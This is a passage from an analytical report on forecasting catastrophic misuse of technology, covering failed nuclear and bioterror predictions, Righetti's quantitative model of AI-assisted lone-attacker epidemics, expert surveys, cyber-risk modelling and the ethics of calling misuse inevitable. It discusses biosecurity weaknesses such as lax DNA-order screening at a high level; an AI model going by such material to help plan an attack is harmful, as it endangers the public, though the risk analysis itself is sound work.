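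Critics told Allison that an attack could not be both inevitable and preventable, as he had called it in his 2004 book. The National Interest's *Preventing the Unthinkable* says in reply that he did not mean "inevitable" literally. The two words don't contradict each other, because he called the attack inevitable only on the current trajectory. But someone has to decide afterwards whether the trajectory changed, and Allison had no agreed test for that.

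### The bet on a biological disaster

In 2017 Rees and Pinker tried to avoid such disputes by writing down their terms. Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died, and "bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker argued that the worst cases so far had been tiny by comparison. A cult in Oregon had made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters had killed five.

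Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in 2020. Rees wins the bet if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it spread naturally from animals. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about which happened. UnHerd noted in 2021 that the deadline had passed without a result, and Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, asked whether it was time to decide a winner. Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, later expected that Rees would have to pay the $400, but thought this would be the wrong result. In his version for The Spectator, Ridley adds that Rees worried that naming a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

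Wherever the virus came from, no terrorist attack caused a million casualties, so the bioterror half of the prediction failed. A laboratory leak would show that carelessness can cause a catastrophe nobody wanted, which would support Snow's view of motives more than the fear of a few murderous people.

### Warnings that came true

A list of famous failed predictions makes forecasters look worse than they are, because people soon forget that correct warnings were predictions. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that using the atomic bomb would start an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later.

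American intelligence officers also expected a major terrorist attack in the summer of 2001, and they were right. *Nuclear Nightmare Closer to Reality* (Allison, 2004) quotes the senior intelligence official John McLaughlin as saying that they had ample warning that summer and adding, in 2004, "We have that same conviction now." No attack of that size on the United States followed the second warning.

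The National Interest's *Not If, but When* contains a similar pair of predictions. Its author had argued for a decade that the United States should expect major attacks on its soil, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 proved him right. He then reasoned from "motive, means and opportunity" that nuclear terrorism would come too. But nuclear terrorism requires a weapon that no terrorist group is known to have had, whereas terrorists could already obtain the means for the attacks he first predicted.

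Governments sometimes carried out the kind of attack that experts feared from terrorists. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States and other Western governments blamed the Syrian government. The attack killed far more people than Aum's, but it doesn't support the experts' predictions, because Lugar's question about chemical weapons covered only terrorists. The Syrian government was fighting for survival, which gave it a strong incentive to use chemical weapons, and it already had a stockpile.

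### Forecasts about AI from 2018

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They described attacks they thought likely if nobody developed adequate defences, but gave no probabilities, so we can check only which kinds of attack have appeared.

Earlier forecasters were most accurate about fraud and deception. They expected criminals to automate tailored scam messages and imitate people's voices, and both are now common. They also expected realistic fake videos of politicians. In March 2022, hackers circulated one in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender, though it was crude and convinced few people.

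They correctly forecast a move toward automated hacking, but it came later than they expected. The clearest case, the GTG-1002 campaign, came in 2025, more than two years after their five-year forecast period ended. They also foresaw that attackers would copy a company's model by questioning it repeatedly, and Anthropic reported such attacks in 2026.

The predictions about physical attacks were the least accurate. They included terrorists adapting commercial drones or robots, and coordinated attacks by swarms of machines that one person controlled. Armed groups do use drones, and a Russian team tried to build an autonomous swarm with Claude, but no well-known terrorist attack has used a swarm.

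As in the wider record of AI misuse, the first crimes to appear were those that took few resources and that many people already had a reason to commit. Forecasts of attacks that required a rare kind of attacker, physical equipment and a new method have mostly not come true, though an attack predicted within five years could still happen later.

### How much a quiet decade teaches

Suppose we consider two views equally likely at first. One puts the chance of an attack in the next ten years at 50 per cent and the other at 5 per cent. The first view gives a quiet decade a 50 per cent chance and the second gives it 95 per cent. If the decade is quiet, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts the probability of the first view at

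(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.34

The pessimistic view has become less likely, but it still has about a one in three chance of being right. The table continues the calculation, assuming that conditions stay the same and that, under each view, the chance stays the same from decade to decade.

| Quiet decades in a row | Probability of the 50% view | Chance of an attack in the next decade |
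|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 34% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% |
| 4 | 7% | 8% |

The conclusion also depends on what a person believed at the start. Someone who begins 90 per cent sure of the pessimistic view should still be 83 per cent sure after one quiet decade.

We also can't treat each failed forecast as separate evidence. Lugar's experts, Allison and the commission all made predictions about roughly the same years, so the same lack of attacks counts against all of them. Their opinions weren't independent either, since Allison answered Lugar's survey and served on the commission.

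We can learn more from several decades without mass destruction than from one only if conditions stay comparable. When making a dangerous virus takes years of training, a decade without an attack is little evidence about a later decade in which an AI system could guide a beginner. It is some evidence about trained people, who could have attacked and didn't. Similarly, the years after 2004 are better evidence about terrorists who cannot get bomb material than about terrorists who can.

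### Motives, barriers or prevention

When a feared attack doesn't happen, forecasters may have overestimated how many people wanted it or underestimated how hard it was, or someone may have prevented it. If few people wanted an attack, investigators should find few attempts even among those able to carry one out. If an attack was harder than expected, they should find people who tried for years and failed without anyone stopping them. If prevention worked, they should find plots or programmes that were progressing until someone intervened.

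There is good evidence that prevention helped keep nuclear weapons from spreading as Kennedy feared. According to Bunn, more states have started and abandoned nuclear weapons programmes than now have nuclear weapons. These states had some motive to build a bomb, and many had the industry to do it. Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure. Other governments may have decided for themselves that a bomb wasn't worth having, and only their records of those decisions can show how much outside pressure mattered.

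Difficulty explains the absence of nuclear terrorism better than a lack of motive does, since both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda wanted a bomb. Prevention and difficulty are hard to separate, because guards and locks help make nuclear material hard to get. Allison's case for prevention would be stronger if investigators identified a group that had nearly bought enough material before officials secured the store or arrested the seller. Attempts that failed in places where security had not improved would suggest that other barriers stopped them.

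Prevention seems a weaker explanation for the absence of a large biological attack. Sotos's count of almost 180,000 authors suggests that many people have at least some relevant training, and Esvelt's test showed how poorly companies guarded the supply of DNA. Aum's failure shows that the work was still hard for a determined group. A survey of failed plots could help show whether difficulty or lack of interest is the better explanation. Thousands of abandoned attempts by competent biologists would suggest that the work was too hard for them, while almost none would suggest that such people rarely want to try.

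If trained people rarely want to attempt mass destruction, that is reassuring about biologists but less so about the untrained people whom Amodei expects AI to equip. We can't tell from the failed forecasts whether those people would use the skills AI gave them.

Snow's prediction included accidents, so assessing it requires different evidence. The Palomares accident suggests that bomb design was an important barrier. Records of how many safety devices failed in each accident would show whether the bombs were well protected or the world was lucky.

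### When survivorship matters

The objection that survivors learn little from their own survival applies to predictions of human extinction, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

That problem doesn't arise for the forecasts scored here. Billions of people would still have been alive to notice a nuclear explosion in one city, a million casualties from a virus or the existence of 25 nuclear states. Even an event that just met Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization could initially leave 85 per cent of humanity alive. The absence of these events is therefore ordinary evidence, and forecasters who expected them should lower their estimates.

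A full-scale nuclear war is an intermediate case, because it might kill most of the people who could have checked the prediction. Researchers can learn more about dangers on that scale from smaller events that leave witnesses, such as false alarms, weapons accidents and failed plots.

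## What forecasters now estimate

Each of Lugar's experts gave a single figure for the chance of a biological attack, so when two disagreed, nobody could tell whether they differed about what terrorists wanted or about what terrorists were able to do. Forecasters now often split the question into parts and estimate each separately, so a reader can see how much of a forecast comes from beliefs about human motives and how much from things that people could change.

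### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker will make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A "lone" attacker can be a group of up to five, as long as no state or terrorist organization directs them. The estimate leaves out states, groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person. He therefore suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

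The model multiplies six quantities:

1. **People:** how many have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
2. **Ability:** the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
3. **Interception:** the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, such as DNA screening and the police.
4. **Attempts:** the share who would try in a given year.
5. **Spread:** the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
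6. **Deaths:** how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti gives separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else who could afford to try. He then asks what would change if AI became a good coach. In this scenario, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and a panel of security specialists rates the attack plans they write with AI's help as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the figures that change in this scenario.

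| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Of those, would overcome real-world obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The third row of the table shows success rates. Righetti's summary tables instead label these figures as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that the police catch experts more often than beginners. The body of his report gives almost the same figures as success rates and explains that biologists have more believable reasons for their orders. Only this reading comes close to his results.

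For science graduates today, 20 million × 1 per cent × 26 per cent gives 52,000 people who could succeed. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, the chance that one of them tries is about 0.16 per cent a year. Righetti puts the chance of spread at about 20 per cent, based on a 40 per cent chance that any known virus would cause an epidemic today, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80 per cent chance that it then takes off. The yearly risk from science graduates is therefore 0.03 per cent. Biology PhDs add 0.12 per cent and everyone else adds less than 0.01, which brings the total to about 0.15 per cent.

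The same calculation for the AI scenario gives 1.1 per cent. Righetti's own figures differ slightly because they come from thousands of simulations that draw each quantity from a range.

| | Today | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
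| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

The main figures are the simulation medians, and the ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals. The average is a better single probability for next year because it accounts for the small chance that the risk is very high. If the simulated risks are spread symmetrically around the median on a logarithmic scale, the intervals imply averages of roughly 0.4 per cent today and 3 per cent with AI coaching.

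In the model, AI coaching also shifts most of the risk from biology PhDs, who are few but account for about three-quarters of it today, to science graduates, who would account for about 60 per cent. Amodei fears this shift, but it depends on AI helping beginners as much as the scenario assumes. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models fell far short of a gain of ten percentage points on the core tasks.

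### How often people would try

The claim about human nature enters the model through the attempt rate. Righetti counts someone as making an attempt if they spend at least a month working on a virus they mean to use as a weapon. He found no direct measurement of this rate, so he compared several kinds of evidence, expressed as attempts per million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year).

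The closest evidence comes from past plots. A database of unconventional weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half seem to have had a science degree. Hardly any wanted a virus that spreads, so the estimate depends on judging who would have wanted one if it had been within reach. The researcher Rose Hadshar compiled a separate set of cases and found about two science graduates who might have wanted one. Righetti uses this evidence to estimate a rate of about 0.01 per million.

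He also looked at attempts to kill the US president. Americans have made about 32 known attempts or plots per 400 million person-years, or just under 0.1 per million. Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer, but that many go unrecorded. He treats these two corrections as cancelling out and uses 0.1. His final estimate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between these two results. Over 40 years of adult life, it would mean about one graduate in 800,000, which is close to Bostrom's guess that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

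Biology PhDs are assigned a rate ten times higher, because they know such a weapon is possible and are more likely to succeed in making one. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, was also a specialist.

A survey of experts and superforecasters suggested much higher rates, from 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs. Righetti thinks some respondents misread the question and treats their answers as an upper limit. He may be right, but even the bottom of the survey's range is more than three times his figure.

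The public record could be misleading in either direction. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, yet some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. But if his attempt rates applied to everyone in the three groups, including those bound to fail, about 2.6 people a year would be trying to make an epidemic virus, or around 80 over the period in which the database lists 13 cases involving any biological agent. Either most attempts never become public, or people who would fail rarely start, or the rates are too high.

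Violence also comes in waves, so an average over several decades may be a poor guide to the next decade. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But publicity doesn't always start a wave. Covid-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

Righetti's 90 per cent interval for science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of ten either way. The next table uses the single values above to show how that uncertainty affects the yearly chance of an epidemic.

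| Attempt rate | Today | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower for everyone | 0.015% | 0.11% |
| Ten times lower for science graduates only | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| Righetti's estimates | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Ten times higher for science graduates only | 0.4% | 7% |
| Ten times higher for everyone | 1.5% | 11% |

At the top of this range, an epidemic of this kind would be more likely than not within a decade if nothing else changed, while at the bottom it would probably not happen for centuries. Both estimates are consistent with what is known about how many people want to cause one.

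The scenario also assumes that AI leads more people to try. Righetti doubles the attempt rates for science graduates and for the third group, reasoning that more people will attempt something if they expect to succeed. In this report's terms, the incentive grows while the motive stays the same. Without the doubling, the yearly risk with AI coaching would be about 0.7 per cent rather than 1.1 per cent. So a large part of the increase comes from a guess about behaviour, which tests of AI models can't check.

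Success also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month of work, about a third would keep going for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. According to the survey's median answers, about 63 per cent of the science graduates who would succeed without AI would work at it for at least a year. To raise the number of successes by much, AI would have to help beginners succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up. These estimates quantify Amodei's point that disturbed people lack patience.

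### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their median estimate of today's risk was 0.1 per cent a year (0.01 to 1), rising to 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3) with AI coaching. The specialists differed from Righetti mainly over how many people AI would make capable. Their median was 350,000, about a third of his estimate.

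The medians agree, but individual reviewers disagreed a lot. For some quantities, one reviewer's whole 90 per cent range lay above another's. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which gave them more to work with but may have drawn them towards his numbers.

### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates from an earlier, larger panel of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This threshold is ten times Righetti's, but the question is not limited to lone attackers.

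The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The organizers then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

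The second and third rows are surprising because the forecast rose slightly more if AI did well on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make a virus, which is much closer to an attack. The experts may have taken a high score as a sign that AI would be powerful in other ways. With only 46 people, the difference may also be noise.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should then have been 1.5 per cent. But a forecaster who learns that AI passed the test five years early could conclude that AI is improving faster than expected, or that the test was easier than it looked and is weaker evidence about real laboratory work.

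The laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices less than forecasters had expected, supported the second conclusion. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported that most forecasters lowered their estimates for a large outbreak in 2028 after learning the result, but only slightly. Superforecasters had predicted the trial more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts had.

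These are the only parts of the forecasts that anyone has been able to check. AI did well on a difficult test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped people with laboratory work less than they expected. Neither error is enough to conclude that forecasters are generally too calm or too alarmed.

### An earlier tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together about 170 superforecasters and subject experts, who debated long-term dangers and tried to change each other's minds. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses the tournament's forecasts to examine whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm. One question in the tournament was how likely a genetically engineered pathogen is to kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years. The last two rows of the table are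 calculated from the others.

| | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Chance by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Implied yearly risk, 2030 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| Implied yearly risk, 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Even after months of discussion, the experts' medians for 2030 and 2050 were about five times as high as the superforecasters'. The two groups were closer on non-engineered pathogens, with the experts' figures two to three times as high. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that in a separate survey about still worse catastrophes, superforecasters again gave lower figures for most biological risks, but the groups almost agreed about natural pathogens (1 per cent against 0.85). Forecasters can consult a long record of natural epidemics, but for engineered ones they have to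 guess at future technology and what people will do with it.

Clancy considers these the best forecasts available and leans towards the superforecasters' figures. Superforecasters have proved accurate on questions that resolve within a few years, but it's unclear how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2100. The subject experts know more biology, but people who choose to study catastrophes may worry about them more than other scientists do.

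The last two rows bear on whether misuse is only a matter of time. If the experts' yearly risk for 2030 to 2050 continued over the following half-century, it would add about 15 percentage points to the total, but their medians rise by little more than two. The experts, who are the more worried group, therefore seem to expect a dangerous few decades followed by a much safer period, with the yearly risk falling to about a seventh of its earlier level. We can't tell why from the medians. Some experts may expect better vaccines and detection, and others may have thought less carefully about the distant date. The medians for different years, taken together, also may not match any one person's view.

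### Forecasting computer crime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to hacking. They model nine kinds of attack, using four numbers for each kind, which are the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage done. They first estimate the harm without AI, then how the four numbers would change if attackers used an AI system with a given score on tests of hacking skill.

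In seven of the nine cases, the AI of the time raised the expected harm, and all four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse, so the fear that AI mainly empowers novices may not carry over to hacking.

Nine security specialists made estimates for one of the nine cases, discussed their differences and then estimated again. Their estimates varied far more for quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than for an attack's chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent and these quantities have no such limit. Still, this pattern matches the biological forecasts, where the attempt rate is one of the hardest numbers to estimate.

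To cover the other cases, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts tended to predict less added risk than the human ones and to be more certain of their answers, so if the human experts are right, the simulated ones tended to be overconfident in estimates that were too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their method's predictions are easier to test than those of the biological models, because companies suffer so many cyberattacks each year that researchers could compare the predictions with what happens.

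### How much weight the numbers can bear

The biological forecasts will be very hard to check, because twenty years without an epidemic from a lone attacker would be likely under both of Righetti's estimates. The chance would be 97 per cent at his figure for today and 81 per cent at his figure for AI coaching.

The panels are also small and unlikely to be typical. About 1,500 experts were invited to the 2025 survey, but only 46 completed it, perhaps because the organizers warned that it could take five to 15 hours. People who already worried about AI and biology had more reason to spend that much time, and some participants came from workshops on that subject.

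The estimates are also not independent. Righetti used the same survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters as evidence for several of his inputs, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended his five superforecaster reviewers because they had answered the survey well. His result and the survey's, both a few tenths of a per cent, therefore partly reflect the same opinions.

Such figures can be only loosely based on evidence. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, for example, participants' median estimate was that an engineered pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses this number but warns that it was probably very subjective, because nobody had tested how well the participants judged probabilities.

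A defender of these forecasts can reply that governments and companies have to make decisions anyway, and that an unstated guess is no better than a stated one. Splitting the guess into parts also shows which evidence would help most. Another laboratory trial could narrow the range for ability, and test orders for DNA could narrow the range for interception. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public about attempts. Righetti expects the estimate for attempts to be among the hardest to improve, so the part of the forecast that depends most on human motives will probably stay the least certain.

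### Safeguards as a variable

Both the experts in the 2025 survey and Righetti treat the outcome as something people can still change. With safeguards, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4, which removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Safeguards would have made little difference to their answers if they had thought human motives made disaster unavoidable. Righetti likewise describes his higher figure as the risk before anyone takes precautions.

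But the 0.4 per cent estimate depends on demanding conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that the most advanced models were closed, that companies protected them against users who try to get round their rules, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders. As of December 2026, the United States has no general screening law, and developers still release capable open-weight models.

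The forecast of 0.4 per cent also leaves out how likely governments and companies are to adopt the measures. The overall risk would be about 0.5 per cent a year if the chance of adoption were 90 per cent, and almost 1.2 per cent if it were 10 per cent. Someone who accepts every number in the survey can therefore still expect the higher risk if they believe that competition will keep governments from acting.

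## What ethicists say about calling misuse inevitable

An observer who predicts that governments won't act may be right, but a senator who predicts this about the Senate is making an excuse. Snow and Hellman meant their predictions as warnings. But a person who contributes to a disaster can claim to have done little wrong because it was coming anyway, and a government can claim that the coming disaster requires powers nobody would grant it against a lesser danger. Neither claim follows from the prediction alone, even if the prediction is true.

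### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Amodei uses this reasoning to argue that nobody can stop AI development. He believes powerful AI probably became inevitable when humanity invented the transistor, and that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". Arms sellers say much the same. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions an allegation that Prince Charles, now the King, defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that someone else would sell the arms if Britain didn't.

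The philosopher Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined such excuses, including the claim that a person's share in some harm is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean to one bandit, but the villagers end up just as hungry. If tiny harms counted for nothing, the second raid would have been innocent. Glover concludes that when harms add up like this, we have to count each person's fraction of the harm.

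The excuse that someone else will do it is harder to dismiss. Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that another scientist will do the work if he refuses. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover defends the consequentialist view that only an act's results matter morally. If an equally good scientist would take the job instead, refusing it doesn't prevent any weapons from being developed.

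Glover therefore looks for less obvious results. He writes that acts of refusal "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", which makes it easier for others to refuse. This gives the scientist a reason to turn the job down, but a weak one if nobody hears about the refusal.

Other philosophers think results are not all that matters. In an example by Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one himself. That villager will die whatever Jim does. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but denied that the answer was obvious, because he thought people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. On his view, the weapons scientist is responsible for his own work even if someone else would otherwise do it.

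Christensen instead disputes the arms sellers' claim that their sales leave the victims no worse off. Another seller might supply the rifles if the first refused, but anyone who sells them also expresses something about the people the regime will use them on, and that harm adds up with each willing seller.

### The misuser's free choice

A developer might also say that only the criminal chose to commit the crime. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If someone freely and knowingly exploits a situation that another person created, that choice usually breaks the causal link between the other person's act and the harm. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife, for example, has not caused a stabbing committed with it. Without a limit like this, we would all be responsible for whatever strangers did with anything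 we made, sold or taught.

The law makes exceptions, however, when a person's job included guarding against the stranger. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because theft was exactly what locking the door would have prevented.

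Scholars of dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, apply similar reasoning to science. The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid, who have written on dangerous biology, treat what malicious outsiders might do as part of the researcher's own ethical problem. On this approach, a provider shares responsibility for misuse that it could have foreseen and prevented with reasonable precautions. Blaming the provider doesn't make the attacker less guilty, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

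Calling misuse inevitable is a poor excuse for a developer, because a developer who predicts the harm cannot later claim that nobody could have foreseen it. They can only argue that nobody could have prevented it.

### A developer who knows how many users will misuse its model

In this invented example, ten million people use a model, and honest users gain a total of $500 million a year from it. A small share of users commit fraud with it, each costing victims $20,000 a year. A filter would stop half of the fraudsters and cost $4 million a year. Adding identity checks would cost another $30 million, and the two precautions together would stop 90% of them.

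The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is negligent for not taking a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The table applies his rule.

| Share of users who commit fraud | Number of fraudsters | Yearly harm with no precautions | Harm the filter prevents | Further harm the checks prevent | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
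| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million | $0.08 million | Neither precaution |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $20 million | $10 million | $8 million | The filter |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $200 million | $100 million | $80 million | The filter and the checks |

The duty to install the filter begins when one user in 25,000 is a fraudster. At one in 10,000, the developer can be almost sure that there will be between 900 and 1,100 fraudsters if users act independently, even though it can't identify any of them in advance. That knowledge doesn't make it wrong to release the model. Carmakers know that some of their customers will drive drunk, and we still let them sell cars. But Hand's rule compares totals, and the people who lose money to fraud may not be the people who benefit from the model. Someone who thinks that is unfair could ask the developer to compensate victims as well.

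The developer has a greater duty once it can identify a particular person. Once OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, it was dealing with a particular person rather than an anonymous share of its users, and calling the police would have taken very little effort.

Developers have a strong duty to guard against very severe misuse even when it is unlikely. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that one user will kill 10,000 people with the model's help. At $10 million a life, close to the value American agencies use, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, twice what honest users gain. If both precautions work as well against this user as against fraudsters, the expected harm falls to $100 million a year. By this reckoning, the developer may release the model only with the precautions, even though the attack would probably not happen for decades.

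### When a rival changes the duty

Now suppose that one user in 10,000 is a fraudster, and that a rival of the same size offers an equally good model without a filter. Four-fifths of the people the first developer's filter refuses switch to the rival. The filter then prevents only $2 million of harm and costs $4 million, so judging by results alone, the developer has no duty to install it. The same is true of the rival and its own filter. But if both installed filters that refused the same people, they would together prevent $20 million of harm for $8 million.

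Each company's excuse also works only as long as the other keeps using it. Once one has installed a filter, a filter at the other would leave the refused fraudsters with nowhere else to go and prevent a further $18 million of harm.

A company is less responsible for enabling misuse if criminals would have a substitute whatever anyone did now, such as an open-weight model they have already downloaded. When companies each justify doing something harmful by saying the others are ready to do it too, they share the responsibility but don't reduce it. Perhaps no company can fix the problem alone, but each can propose an agreement or support a law that binds them all.

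Delaying a release still helps when a rival would move nearly as fast. If the rival is sure to release an equally dangerous model four months later, a developer who waits until then prevents four months of misuse and gives everyone else four more months to prepare.

MacAskill (2014) defends replaceability as a consideration in choosing a career, arguing that every moral theory should recognize making a difference as one important consideration. He asks what people who want to help others have most reason to do, not whom to blame for a harm, so his argument doesn't clear the weapons scientist. It does suggest that a refusal that changes nothing is a poor use of effort when the person could campaign for a rule instead.

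### What the prediction seems to license

Bostrom describes how far a government might go to stop mass destruction. He calls his scenario the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them.

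Bostrom calculates that governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. They might save money, because the system could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. Because punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people on suspicion for every genuine plotter once a few great cities lay in ruins. With a residual of 8,000 people, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

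Bostrom claims that his hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the ones against, and he doesn't say that anyone should build this system. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He also suggests it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials and vetting the staff who handle them.

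Bostrom worries about waiting to build the Panopticon, because it would take many years and a newly discovered danger might allow only days or hours. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. One protection he proposes is a design that requires several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate.

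Bostrom says the strength of his reason for the Panopticon is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Someone who calls catastrophe certain therefore has a case about a hundred times as strong as someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance. But the stakes are so high that even a small probability may seem to be enough to justify the system. Its tags would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is an attack that kills 1.2 billion people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that each year amounts to 120,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, preventing them would be worth $1.2 trillion. Critics of the Panopticon therefore need to do more than question whether disaster is inevitable. They also need to show that the system would do great harm, that it wouldn't work, or that something gentler would.

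### Objections to surveillance

The Panopticon's greatest harm might be another kind of AI misuse. Amodei fears that a government could use AI to read everyone's communications and list all the people who disagree with it, and whoever ran the Panopticon would be able to do this. If the Panopticon created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a tyranny as bad as the attack it prevented, that would cancel the benefit calculated above. Nobody knows the probability of such a tyranny any better than the probability of the attack.

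Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the language of security. When officials call something a threat to survival, they are asking the public to accept exceptional measures. A threat is usually direct and close, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain, and may consist only of conditions that could lead to harm. If governments use emergency powers against mere possibilities, it is hard to say where those powers should end. Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what counts as protecting humanity, and fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

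Ćirković thinks these critics have misunderstood Bostrom, who means his measures to be proportionate to the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, but the people who judge the size of the threat may be the same people who would gain the powers, and his calls for proportion wouldn't stop them from exaggerating it.

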